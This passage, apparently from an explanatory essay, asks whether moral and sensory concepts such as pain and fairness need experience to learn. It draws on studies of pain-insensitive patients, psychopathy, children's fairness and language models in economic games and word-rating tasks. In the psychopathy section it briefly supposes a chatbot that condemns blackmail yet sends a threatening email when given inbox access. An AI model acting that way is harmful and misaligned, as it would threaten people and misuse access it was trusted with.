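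The two groups show that people can lack sight or physical pain and still master many of the words that seem to depend on it. They don't show that someone with no senses or feelings at all could do the same. If the patients born without pain rely on grief to understand it, as Danziger's team suggested, a learner with no feelings would have no such substitute.

The mistakes made by people born without pain or sight are an equally poor guide to what a text-only model would get wrong. A blind person may rarely have heard anyone mention an elephant's colour, because the people around her had no reason to, whereas a language model's training text contains many references to grey elephants. It presumably also contains many complaints about paper cuts.

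### Whether pain can be described as colour can

People can describe how colours relate to one another. Orange lies between red and yellow, and pink is a pale red. A blind person can learn a good deal of this arrangement, even if she can't learn what any one colour looks like.

Pain has less of this structure than colour does. Pains vary in strength, place and duration, and some burn while others throb, but pain has no equivalent of the colour wheel. It isn't obvious whether a burning pain is more like a stinging one or an aching one. Pains are easiest to order by strength, and the patients' normal ratings on Danziger's questionnaire suggest that they had learned much of this order from other people.

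In one respect, a learner could find out more about pain than about colour from what people say and do, because pain has more effect on behaviour. If bananas had always been blue, most people's lives would have been much the same. But pain makes people cry out, limp, lie awake and beg for it to stop. Philosophers have long wondered whether someone could see colours systematically swapped, so that ripe tomatoes looked to her as grass looks to others, without anybody noticing. A swap of pain and pleasure would be much harder to hide, because burns would feel pleasant to her and she would keep touching the hot stove.

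But what people can't learn from talk may matter more for pain than for color. A blind person can explain that stop signs are red so that drivers notice them, without knowing how red looks. When Paul explains why people want an injection at the dentist's, he has to say that drilling hurts. Mørch thinks the feeling of pain itself explains why people avoid it. If she is right, Paul's explanation depends on something he knows only from other people or by comparing it with his own unhappiness. He might answer every question on Danziger's questionnaire as anyone else would and still have good reason to say that he finds pain hard to understand.

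## People with psychopathy, who feel pain but respond little to others' pain

The patients born unable to feel pain had roughly normal empathy. People with psychopathy, by contrast, know from experience what pain is like, but other people's pain seems to trouble them little. If Kahane is right that a first pain also teaches us not to inflict pain on others, people with psychopathy either never learned this or learned it and ignore it.

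Psychopathy is a cluster of personality traits. *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women* lists shallow emotions, a lack of empathy and remorse, manipulativeness, impulsivity, aggression and antisocial behaviour. Researchers who study prisoners usually measure it with the revised Psychopathy Checklist. A trained assessor interviews each prisoner, reads their file and scores them out of 40. *The Link between Individual Personality Traits and Criminality* puts the usual cut-off at about 30. Studies of students and the general public mostly use questionnaires instead, so their "highly psychopathic" participants may be undergraduates who are only fairly callous. Researchers disagree about whether psychopathy is a distinct category or one end of a scale that includes everyone.

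### How much their own pain hurts

People with psychopathic traits feel pain, though perhaps somewhat less than others do. *Pain Processing in a Social Context and the Link with Psychopathic Personality* cites a finding that people with psychopathic tendencies had a higher pain threshold, meaning that a stimulus had to be stronger to hurt them. *Own Pain Distress Mediates the Link Between the Lifestyle Facet of Psychopathy* reports that most kinds of psychopathic traits were associated with less distress at one's own pain.

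The same study measured how distressing people thought others' pain was. Only the "lifestyle" traits, such as impulsivity and irresponsibility, were associated with lower estimates, and people's distress at their own pain statistically accounted for at least some of this link. Some people with these traits may therefore underestimate others' pain because they judge it by their own, as the pain-free patients perhaps did when they watched the accidents. Although this is only a correlation, it makes people with psychopathy an imperfect test of whether feeling pain is enough to teach someone about harm, since their own pain may have been less distressing than most people's.

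### Wrong even if the rules allow it

Much of the argument about whether people with psychopathy understand morality concerns the moral/conventional task, which the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed for children in the 1970s. The experimenter describes an act, such as one child hitting another or a child wearing pyjamas to school, and asks whether it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains that the follow-up questions are more revealing. The experimenter asks whether the act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or the school had no rule against it, and why it is wrong. Most people, including most four-year-olds, say that hitting would be wrong whatever the teacher said, because it hurts someone, but that pyjamas would be fine if the teacher allowed them. Someone who had only memorised a list of forbidden acts could answer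 the first question but would have trouble with the others.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of the task to ten psychopathic prisoners and ten other prisoners, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The other prisoners answered much as ordinary adults do, but the psychopathic prisoners responded the same way to both kinds of act. Blair later reported similar results for children with psychopathic tendencies. One explanation is that people who don't empathise with victims fail to see suffering as a reason against hurting someone that holds even when an authority permits it.

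Blair's prisoners tended to deny that any of the acts they were asked about, such as hitting or talking in class, would be acceptable, whoever permitted it, as the philosopher Neil Levy notes in *Psychopaths and blame*. Taken at their word, they thought talking in class was wrong in the way hitting is, rather than that hitting merely broke a school rule. This does not quite fit Levy's conclusion that for psychopaths, hurting someone is no more wrong than double-parking.

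A prisoner who suspects that someone is judging his attitude has an obvious motive to be strict about everything, because that is the safest way to answer. He might answer this way even if he can tell which acts would be wrong without a rule, or he might do so because he can't tell. Blair's results fit either explanation.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy. They used a forced-choice format instead of free ratings to try to prevent strategic answers. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong, which is more cautious than saying that they do know. Their study deserves more weight than Blair's because it had more than five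 times as many prisoners, although the change of format means it was not an exact replication.

It is also unclear what failing the task shows. Blair's version relied partly on how serious people thought each act was, and the philosopher David Shoemaker objects that seriousness may explain much of why people usually distinguish moral from conventional acts. He cites a study by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker in which ordinary children stopped making the distinction when the conventional acts seemed as serious as the moral ones. A prisoner who fails might therefore differ from other people only in how serious they consider various acts.

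### Small differences in judgement

Other tests have also found less impairment in moral judgement than the behaviour of psychopathic people would suggest. In a 2013 review of the moral/conventional task and five others, Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that any deficits seem subtle.

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants, leaving out the moral/conventional task. Some of the studies used dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a train that will otherwise kill five people. In others, participants said which reasons mattered most in a difficult case, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife. The overall correlation between psychopathy and atypical moral judgement was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent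 of the variation. The true figure may be smaller, because the correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, though this difference just missed statistical significance.

Even this small correlation doesn't measure misunderstanding alone. Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to push the man as a sign of a deficit, but a utilitarian philosopher might push him and still understand the word "wrong" as well as anyone.

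They also analysed studies of which considerations people treat as morally relevant, with 4,294 participants. More psychopathic people gave less weight to harm, with a correlation of −0.26, and somewhat less weight to fairness, purity and authority. The correlation for harm is nearly twice the size of the overall correlation for judgement, but it wasn't significantly larger than those for the other concerns. These studies measured how much harm matters to people, which is different from whether they can recognise it.

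*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* gave 102 students a set of dilemmas and asked two questions that researchers often treat as one: "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they would sacrifice one person to save others, but no more likely to call it acceptable. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser had earlier found that psychopathic offenders judged such dilemmas much as other people did, and concluded that they know right from wrong but don't care. The students' answers fit this view, though students might not actually do what they said they would.

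One finding does look like a gap in understanding. In three studies, Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, found that psychopathy impaired people's judgements about frightening others but had little effect on their judgements about physically hurting them. A man with psychopathy might see that it is wrong to punch his neighbour but see little wrong with following her home at night. According to an old theory, people with psychopathy feel unusually little fear. If that is true, the result supports the idea that people need to experience fear to understand why causing it is wrong. But people with psychopathy might instead recognise fear well enough and think that it doesn't matter.

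### Feeling with someone when told to

If people with psychopathy can judge harm but don't care about it, they may be able to imagine another person's pain but not do so. *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy* (Meffert and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 controls. The participants lay in a brain scanner and watched clips of hands interacting, some of them painfully, first without special instructions and then after being told to feel with the people in the clips. The researchers also had the participants experience similar interactions, to identify the brain regions that responded when it happened to them.

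These regions responded less in the offenders than in the controls when the offenders simply watched the clips, but the difference became much smaller when they tried to empathize with the people in them. In *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize*, Yandell quotes Christian Keysers, one of the researchers, as saying that such people have a switch for empathy and that "by default, it seems to be off."

The image of a switch may be too simple. As the scans of people born without pain showed, activity in regions associated with pain doesn't prove that the offenders felt any. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* says the study suggests an ability that the offenders don't use spontaneously, but calls this reading somewhat speculative because the evidence is purely neural. There is also evidence against the idea that their response is weak by default. In *Brain Basis of Psychopathy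 in Criminal Offenders and General Population*, psychopathic offenders who watched violent scenes showed stronger activity than healthy controls in several regions linked to emotion, including the insula and parts of the cingulate cortex.

Still, if Meffert and colleagues are right, the offenders' indifference isn't simply an inability to represent pain. A man who can empathize, when told to, with someone whose hand is being hurt must have some idea of what to feel, and he can draw on his own experience of pain. The pain-free patients seem to make this effort without being told to, even though they have less experience to draw on.

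### "Wrong" in inverted commas

Many philosophers think that moral judgement necessarily involves some motivation, so a man who sincerely judges that he ought not to rob a pensioner must be at least slightly reluctant to do it. This view is called internalism, like the one Kahane attacked, but it concerns judgements rather than reasons. A psychopathic prisoner who sincerely says that robbery is wrong but feels no reluctance at all would be a counterexample. The philosopher Adina Roskies called such people "walking counterexamples".

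Internalists usually reply that a psychopath who calls something wrong doesn't mean it. R. M. Hare suggested that people can use a moral word in inverted commas, to say roughly that something is what others call "wrong". An atheist tour guide does something similar when she tells visitors that a well is holy. She can tell them which wells are holy and what pilgrims may do there without ever making a mistake, even though she doesn't think anything is holy. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine, relying partly on Blair's results, argue that psychopaths "do not mean what the rest of us mean" by moral words.

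The simplest version of this reading is that a prisoner who says "wrong" means only "against the rules". He should then say that hitting would be fine wherever the rules allowed it. Blair's prisoners did not say this, and among those tested by Aharoni and his colleagues, the more psychopathic did no worse than the less psychopathic. But a prisoner could instead mean "what most people would condemn". He would then say that hitting is wrong even where the rules allow it, because he knows that most people would still condemn it, just as the guide knows that a well stays holy after the council closes it.

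No list of correct verdicts could rule out this second version. A better test would be whether he ever thinks most people are mistaken about what is wrong, as a person with the concept can. Someone who uses "wrong" only to report other people's opinions would contradict himself by saying "Everyone thinks this is fine, but it's wrong".

*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study of American online workers in which some said whether they personally found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathy is associated with differences in both kinds of judgment. This doesn't perfectly fit either the view that people with psychopathy merely repeat society's verdicts or the view that they understand morality fully but don't care about it. On both views, they should know what society's verdicts are.

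Victor Kumar takes a middle position. He thinks Blair's results show at most an incomplete grasp of moral concepts, and that psychopaths can still make "proto moral judgments". This seems the most natural description of someone who judges most harms correctly but is unreliable about fear. If so, that person has the concept without fully mastering it, like the man who was wrong about embezzlement. Internalists can still insist that a judgement without any motivation isn't a moral one, but this is then a claim about what to call a moral judgement, which further tests of prisoners' verdicts won't settle.

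### Correct verdicts from a system that feels nothing

The inverted-commas reading fits a text-only model rather well. A model might say "That's cruel" only because people would call it cruel, and it would then have no standard of its own for concluding that everyone is wrong about boiling lobsters. Yet a model might not need feelings to satisfy internalism. As with Wedgwood's rule for "ought", it might be enough for the model to act reliably on its verdicts, unless motivation itself has to be felt.

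If psychopathic people instead have moral concepts but lack concern, then a system's indifference is no reason to deny that it has the concepts. But the evidence from the prisoners doesn't show that a system without feelings could acquire them. The prisoners have felt pain and cried out themselves, and they may have learned the word "pain" that way.

On the second reading, correct verdicts are also a poor guide to conduct. The students with more psychopathic traits gave ordinary answers about what was acceptable but unusual ones about what they would do. A chatbot that condemns blackmail in conversation might likewise send a threatening email when it has access to an inbox. The comparison with prisoners could make such a system seem more sinister than it is, though. A man who robs a pensioner wants her money, and his indifference to her only removes a possible restraint. A system without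 feelings may have no such motive, so whether it harms her will depend on what its training has disposed it to do.

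## How children come to understand fairness

If learning what "fair" means requires experience, the experience has to be social. A girl who grew up alone on an island would still burn her hand and fall out of trees, but nobody would ever take her turn or eat more than his share.

### Bargaining and being wronged

Jean Piaget thought that children get the idea of fairness mainly from one another. Around 1930 he studied Swiss children playing marbles, and asked them where the rules came from and whether anyone could change them. Younger children treated the rules as sacred and thought they came from adults, though the children often broke them. By about ten, children thought players could change a rule if everyone agreed. Piaget also told children stories about punishments and unequal treatment. Up to seven or eight, they tended to say that whatever an adult had decided was fair. Older children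 insisted on equality, and from about eleven they began to make allowances, for instance for a smaller child.

His explanation was that an adult can impose a rule, but another child can refuse to play. To keep the game going, each child has to offer terms the others will accept.

Elliot Turiel, who devised the moral/conventional task, and Judith Smetana agree that children build moral concepts for themselves, but they emphasise children's experience of how actions affect people. A boy who loses his turn on the swing, or sees a girl cry when she loses hers, can work out from the effect that taking someone's turn is wrong. Eating a snack standing up upsets nobody, so he learns that it is wrong only from a teacher. Researchers who observed nursery schools found that children protested when someone hit them or snatched a toy, but mostly left adults to deal with breaches of convention.

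On Turiel and Smetana's account, the boy's experience is evidence about what happens when people treat each other badly, and a learner could find much of the same evidence in text. Piaget's account is less favourable to learning from text, because someone who only reads about bargains learns what terms other people accepted but never has to give up their own terms because nobody will play with them. Human feedback doesn't obviously provide that experience, since the people who rate a model's answers are more like Piaget's adults than like the other children.

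Infants seem to expect equal shares before they can bargain with anyone. *Young Children's Development of Fairness Preference* describes an experiment in which 19-month-olds looked longer when one of two puppets received both items than when each received one. Psychologists usually take longer looking to mean surprise. Other researchers found similar expectations at 15 months, and *The Altruism Prioritization Engine* cites evidence of them at four months. But a baby can be surprised by an unequal division without thinking anyone has done wrong.

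### Refusing less and refusing more

When children are old enough to act on a dislike of unequal shares, their response already depends on who gets the larger share. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. The children who made the decisions were aged 4 to 15.

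Blake and colleagues looked at whether children refused unequal divisions of treats more often than equal ones. Two children of the same sex and similar age sat facing each other, each with a tray of treats. One child, the decider, could pull a green handle, which delivered the treats to both, or a red handle, which tipped all the treats into a bowl so that neither child got any. The other child had no say. Each decider made 16 choices, and in half of them both trays held one treat. In the other half, some deciders were always offered one treat against the other child's four, while the rest were always offered four against the other child's one.

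In all seven societies, children came to refuse to accept less than another child. This began by the age of four to six in the United States and Canada, but only by ten in Mexico. Children came to refuse to accept more only in the United States, Canada and Uganda, several years after they began refusing less.

Refusing to get less may not show a sense of fairness. A child who throws away her one treat so that a boy can't have four might just not want him to get ahead of her. Blake and colleagues consider this possibility and suggest that the Mexican children, from a Maya village of about 500 people where most of the pairs knew each other, may have felt less competitive. Disappointment also seems to play a part. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* reports that children of all the ages tested sometimes refused the smaller share even when no other child was there to get the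 larger one.

Refusing to get more looks more like fairness towards someone else, but it also costs more, since the child gives up four treats instead of one. A formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt makes the difference clear. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, state it as follows:

- if I get less than you, the outcome is worth (my share) − α × (your share − my share);
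- if I get at least as much as you, it is worth (my share) − β × (my share − your share).

Here α measures how much a person dislikes having less than someone else, and β how much they dislike having more. Refusing a division leaves both children with nothing, which is worth 0. Getting one treat while the other child gets four is worth 1 − 3α, so a child should refuse it if α is above one third. Getting four while the other child gets one is worth 4 − 3β, so she should refuse it only if β is above four thirds. Corazzini and colleagues give typical adult values of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. An adult with those values would refuse the first division and accept the second.

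Judging by the sums, the older children who gave up four treats seem to have been motivated by more than dislike of the gap, though adults' choices about money may be a poor guide to children's choices about sweets. The children may also have cared how they looked to others. The experiments in *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* support this, because eight- and nine-year-olds refused the larger share only when a partner was present. Blake and colleagues also suggest that children in some societies may refuse an advantage to keep a reputation as good partners, which would serve their own long-term interests.

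"The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies" suggests that culture matters more for refusing an advantage than for refusing a disadvantage. The Ugandan schools in the study had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who may have encouraged Western norms of equality, but this is a guess. Children elsewhere might also start refusing an advantage after 15. If the guess is right, though, children learn this part of fairness partly from what the people around them say and do.

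### What children learn from talk

Besides passing on moral norms, people use language to start, maintain, revise and coordinate them, according to Li and Tomasello (2021), cited by Yu and colleagues. For example, two girls sharing a swing might agree to take ten turns each. When one stays on for a fifteenth, the other says, "You promised!" Later they decide that a younger brother should get longer turns because he is slower to climb on.

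Without language, the girls could hardly have made so exact an agreement, or given the brother's slowness as a reason to change it. So if Li and Tomasello are right, text contains much of the activity through which people make norms of fairness. Pain is different, because a burn hurts whether or not anyone says so. But the girl who said "ten turns each" also took on an obligation that her friend could hold her to. A model doesn't take on that obligation by learning to predict the sentence.

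Deaf children provide some evidence of what happens when children have a social life but little language. Most have hearing parents, and some are not exposed to a sign language until they start school. Psychologists have tested whether deaf children understand that other people can have false beliefs. In a typical test, a doll puts a marble in a basket and leaves, another doll moves the marble to a box, and the child says where the first doll will look for it. Most hearing children answer correctly by about five. Deaf children who have signed with deaf parents from birth do about as well, but those who learned to sign late often fail for years longer.

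A similar pattern appeared among deaf adults in Nicaragua, where deaf children who came together in new schools from the late 1970s had created a sign language. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that the first group of signers, who had few signs for mental states, did worse on a false-belief task than younger signers who had learned a richer form of the language. When Pyers and Senghas retested the older signers about two years later, they had learned more signs for mental states and did better.

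These findings matter for fairness because judging whether someone acted unfairly often depends on what they believed. A boy who takes the larger slice because he thinks the two are equal hasn't cheated his sister. The late signers had surely quarrelled over toys and lost their turns, so ordinary social experience doesn't seem to teach children about beliefs at the usual age unless they can also talk about them. But children who can't talk with their families also miss jokes, explanations and arguments, so it is hard to tell whether the delay comes from lacking the words or missing the conversations. A language model's training text supplies the words and includes an enormous number of other people's conversations.

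Children can know a norm of fairness without following it. Blake and colleagues note that American preschoolers know that people should share equally but are reluctant to accept a disadvantage themselves.

### Language models as players

Researchers have given language models the games that economists use to study fairness in adults. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse, and then neither gets anything.

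In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues had eight models play the dictator game in the role of the dictator, who decides how to split a sum with another player. People give away about 28 per cent on average, but most of the models usually gave half, and when they didn't, they tended to give more than half.

Einwiller and colleagues tested whether these choices depended on the wording of the instructions by writing ten neutral versions and running each ten times. They also varied the sum, the currency and the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The models from DeepSeek and Anthropic stayed close to an even split when the wording or the sum changed. Google's Gemini was erratic. It gave away much more when the money was in "BTC" than in "Bitcoin", though they are the same currency, and it became more generous as the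 sum grew, whereas people become less generous. Some system prompts made several models markedly more generous.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, found that giving four models a list of options instead of letting them answer freely significantly changed their choices in about half of the games.

In the ultimatum game, models' offers are often close to people's. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent of the total, compared with a human average of 40 per cent, while the newest OpenAI models tested offered less. Affonso planned to test other framings of the games but did not do so on a large scale, so the offers might change if the games were reworded.

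The models' refusals match people's less well. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, gave three models the same instructions and offers that people had received in an earlier experiment. The models accepted nearly any offer above 20 coins out of 100, whereas people accepted more often as the offers rose. Corazzini and colleagues found that Gemma-7B, a small Google model, accepted almost any positive offer. They estimated its α at 0.454 and its β at 0.542, so it seemed to dislike being ahead of the other player more than being behind, the reverse of the usual human pattern.

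Their figure for α is probably too high. Under the formula, a player with an α of 0.454 would refuse 2 coins out of 10, and one who accepts just 1 must have an α of at most one eighth. The figure for β is also doubtful, because it comes from offers in the ultimatum game, where a proposer may offer half only to avoid a refusal. But the dictators in Einwiller and colleagues' study, whose offers nobody could refuse, also gave half.

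If the pattern is real, it is the opposite of the one seen in children. The children in Blake and colleagues' study objected first to getting less, and in four of the societies they showed no sign of ever objecting to getting more. The models readily give up an advantage and accept a disadvantage. This may be because training rewards them for being agreeable, or because they have no interests of their own to protect. Einwiller and colleagues suggest similar explanations for the even splits, including that a model may treat fairness as the safe answer.

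Other results are evidence against a general preference for equality in models. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), people and models divided goods in problems where an equal division was less efficient. In one problem, about a third of the people chose the equal division, but GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. Models can also be stricter than people. In *Outraged AI* (2025), models judged how someone else had divided 30 units and could pay to punish the divider. The models punished a split of 16 to 14 far more than an even one, and almost as much as a split of 20 to 10. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishing became more expensive, but the price affected the models' decisions less.

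### A player with nothing to lose

The models' indifference to cost is less surprising given that they had nothing to spend. The instructions in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) describe the model's tokens as having "real monetary value", but the model can't buy anything with them. Wang and colleagues quote one model's objection that it could not accept tokens as payment.

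Blake and colleagues define inequity aversion as a willingness to sacrifice material payoffs for greater equality. A model that gives away half of an imaginary 10 dollars sacrifices nothing, so its choices would not show inequity aversion even if they matched people's perfectly. A student answering a questionnaire about imaginary money has nothing at stake either, but she can draw on times when someone short-changed her.

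A match between a model's choices and people's could show that the model knows what people consider fair, which is part of mastering the concept. Kitadai and colleagues found some evidence of this when they gave each simulated player the measured traits of a real person. The models' pattern of refusing low offers became much more like people's, and the gap between GPT-4o's results and the human results shrank by about two thirds. But the traits included how much the person disliked having less than others, so the instructions supplied part of the answer.

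Descriptions of the experiments may also be in models' training data. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models refuse more unfair offers in the ultimatum game after researchers use prompts to induce sadness or disgust in them, as sad or disgusted people do. But the game is so widely studied that the models may be reproducing published results. A dispute with no published results, such as who should get the window seat after a cancelled flight, would better test whether a model can apply the concept.

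Accepting an unfair offer does not show that a model lacks the concept of fairness. A tenant who accepts a bad deal from her landlord may know that it is unfair. To find out whether a model knows that 20 coins out of 100 is an unfair offer, researchers would do better to ask it whether the offer is fair than whether it would accept.

Affonso's games came somewhat closer to Piaget's marbles, because many lasted ten rounds and players could respond to each other. In games where players could cooperate or take advantage of each other, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after the other player had cooperated and 5 per cent of the time after they had not. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in either case. Both models had presumably read a great deal about cooperation, so text alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Affonso attributes it mainly to how the developers trained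 them. A child whose friends walk off because she always goes first may offer them the first turn next time, but a model's weights don't change during a game, so it learns nothing that it can use in the next one.

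## Language models asked about felt and abstract words, with and without pictures

Researchers can also ask a model about words directly, instead of inferring what it understands from how it divides imaginary money. Psychologists have already asked thousands of people such questions, so researchers can compare a model's answers with human ones. If a learner needs experience to understand words for feelings, models should do worst on questions about how things feel.

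### Ratings of 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, gave four models the questions from two surveys. In one, 829 people at the University of Glasgow rated words on scales such as valence (how good or bad a thing is) and arousal (how exciting or calming it is). In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses and through movements of five parts of the body. One of the senses was interoception, by which people notice things inside their own bodies, such as hunger or a racing heart. The surveys had about 4,442 words in common.

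When Xu and colleagues asked ChatGPT how much it experienced each thing, it kept replying that it had no body, so they asked how much human beings experience each thing instead. A model can answer this second question well using information about what people feel.

The models agreed closely with people on valence. The correlation between their average ratings and people's was 0.93 for GPT-4, 0.90 for GPT-3.5, 0.87 for Gemini and 0.78 for PaLM, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Three of the models reached about 0.65 on arousal. Agreement was generally lower for the senses, and lowest for movement.

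Xu and colleagues also checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with each other. Testing each model on each scale, they found no sign that the models fell short in 16 of 28 comparisons on the Glasgow scales, including all four for valence. The same was true in 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. These results are less impressive than they sound, because someone who always gave the average answer would agree with most people better than they agree with one another, and predicting text may be a good way to learn that answer.

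Still, the result is relevant to the learner who knew "harm" and "help" from only four sentences and couldn't tell which was bad. GPT-3.5, which had learned from text and human feedback without any pictures, could sort thousands of words into good and bad about as well as people can.

GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini all did badly on interoception, the scale closest to pain and grief. Their agreement with people was between 1.8 and 4.1 standard deviations lower than people's agreement with each other. GPT-4's was only 0.11 lower, too little to count as a difference. GPT-4 has no body either, so the lack of a body can't fully explain why the other models did badly.

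GPT-3.5 did very well on valence and badly on inner sensation, as one might expect of a learner who has heard that an experience is bad but doesn't know what it is like. GPT-4 did well on both. This hardly shows that it knows what hunger feels like, because the inner-sensation scale measures which words people connect with bodily feelings, and a model can learn that from what people say.

These models are old. Xu and colleagues questioned OpenAI's two models in May and June 2023, and their Gemini was version 1.0.

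### Whether pictures explain the improvement

OpenAI and Google had trained GPT-4 and Gemini on pictures as well as text, but GPT-3.5 and PaLM only on text. Xu and colleagues compared each multimodal model with the text-only model from the same company. The multimodal models' ratings were closer to people's on the scales for vision, touch and how easily something can be pictured. In general, the more strongly a scale was linked to sight in human ratings, the more the multimodal model improved on the text-only one. The strength of that link accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement across scales for OpenAI's models and 26 per cent for Google's.

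Xu and colleagues suggest that what a model learns through one sense can carry over to related senses. A person can tell from a photograph that a cactus would be unpleasant to touch. If models can make similar inferences, pictures of injuries might improve what they know about pain.

However, GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its training on pictures. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of the pictures, because the companies reveal little about how they train their models. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, performed about as well as GPT-4, so pictures don't seem necessary for results this good.

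The measure of a scale's link to sight also ignored whether the link was positive or negative. Interoception ranked among the scales most strongly linked to sight, probably because people can't see most of what they feel inside their bodies. GPT-4's improvement on interoception therefore contributes to the 70 per cent figure, although photographs seem unlikely to teach a model about sensations such as hunger.

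### What comes to mind with an abstract word

A rating scale reveals part of the answer, because the question itself mentions bodily feelings. Chlapanis and colleagues asked a more open question of 21 models, which were much newer than Xu's and included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

The researchers asked a model to name four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The instructions included an example, "sympathy", with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". Another language model then sorted the answers into the four kinds shown in the example: things people sense (hug), social things (friends), inner states (joy) and mere associations (sun). The researchers sorted some of the answers again by hand, which made little difference to the results.

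The models gave many more associations than people did, and far fewer emotions and other inner states. Chlapanis and colleagues then compared the mix of answers for each word. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B from 2024, had an average correlation with people of about 0.37. The researchers estimate that two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Larger and newer models did no better, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 0.26. The models also resembled one another more than they resembled people.

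Part of this gap may come from the design. People answered about German nouns, while the models saw English translations, which can bring different things to mind. But a second experiment, with a separate set of words and human answers, produced the same finding. Its task was to give five clues that would let a partner guess the word. The best model reached 0.33 according to the main text and 0.36 according to the appendix, against 0.91 for people.

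The human figures are also hard for any single learner to match, because they come from comparing one group's average with another's. One person's four answers for "justice" would probably match a group's average rather badly too. Chlapanis and colleagues ran each model ten times, but ten answers from one model may vary less than answers from ten people. More runs hardly helped one small model, for which they estimated a correlation of 0.309 from ten runs and 0.322 from a hundred.

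In the second experiment, the best model reached only 0.53 on concrete words, where people again exceeded 0.9. Models therefore seem to answer such questions differently from people whether the word is concrete or abstract, although Chlapanis and colleagues describe the gap as specific to abstract concepts. A lack of feelings is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The shortage of emotional associations is harder to explain away, because every model showed it. But a model may not need these associations to understand a word. On hearing "betrayal", a woman might think of her sister and how sick she felt, while a lexicographer might think of treason. The lexicographer could still be the better judge of whether something was a betrayal.

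### Rating words for emotion and morality

The same 21 models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues told them which kind of content to consider. The models rated 751 English nouns on 14 scales by their agreement with statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion". Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average correlation of 0.76. The estimate for people is 0.89 in the main text but 0.78 in the appendix, so the best model was either fairly close to people or practically level with them.

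One of the scales was morality, but the appendix gives only an average across morality, emotion, thought and polarity, which is how positive or negative a word is. The average ranged from 0.59 for the smallest Gemma model to 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Size mattered little. Llama 3.1 scored 0.74 with 8 billion weights and 0.75 with 70 billion, whereas its score on the sensory scales rose from −0.16 to 0.73.

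So the smaller Llama had learned from text which words people connect with feelings and morality, even though it did very badly on colour and taste. If text taught models less about feelings than about sights and smells, it should have done worse on feelings. But the morality scale is an easy test. "Murder" and "charity" should both score highly on it, so a model could do well just by recognising when people are talking about right and wrong.

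The larger models also did well on the senses, where Xu's models had done badly. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.87. But the words and scales differed from Xu's, and none of the scales covered sensations inside the body, so it isn't clear whether newer models do better on interoception. Most still did poorly at identifying which words people relate to their own movement, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 0.12.

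### Changing one word

A model could know which words people connect with morality and still misjudge what people do. Dillion and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's ratings. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 did so well because the wording was familiar. They changed a few words in each of 30 scenarios, or in one case a single letter, so that it looked much the same but meant something different.

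A sample of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four language models were given both versions: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama trained further on people's answers in psychology experiments. The instructions warned both people and models that some acts would seem strange and that this wasn't a mistake.

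These are some of the average ratings, with the original scenario first and the reworded one second:

| What the person did | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Lashed his pony with a whip / with a blade of grass | −1.96 / −1.10 | −3.58 / −3.56 |
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |
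| Campaigned to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
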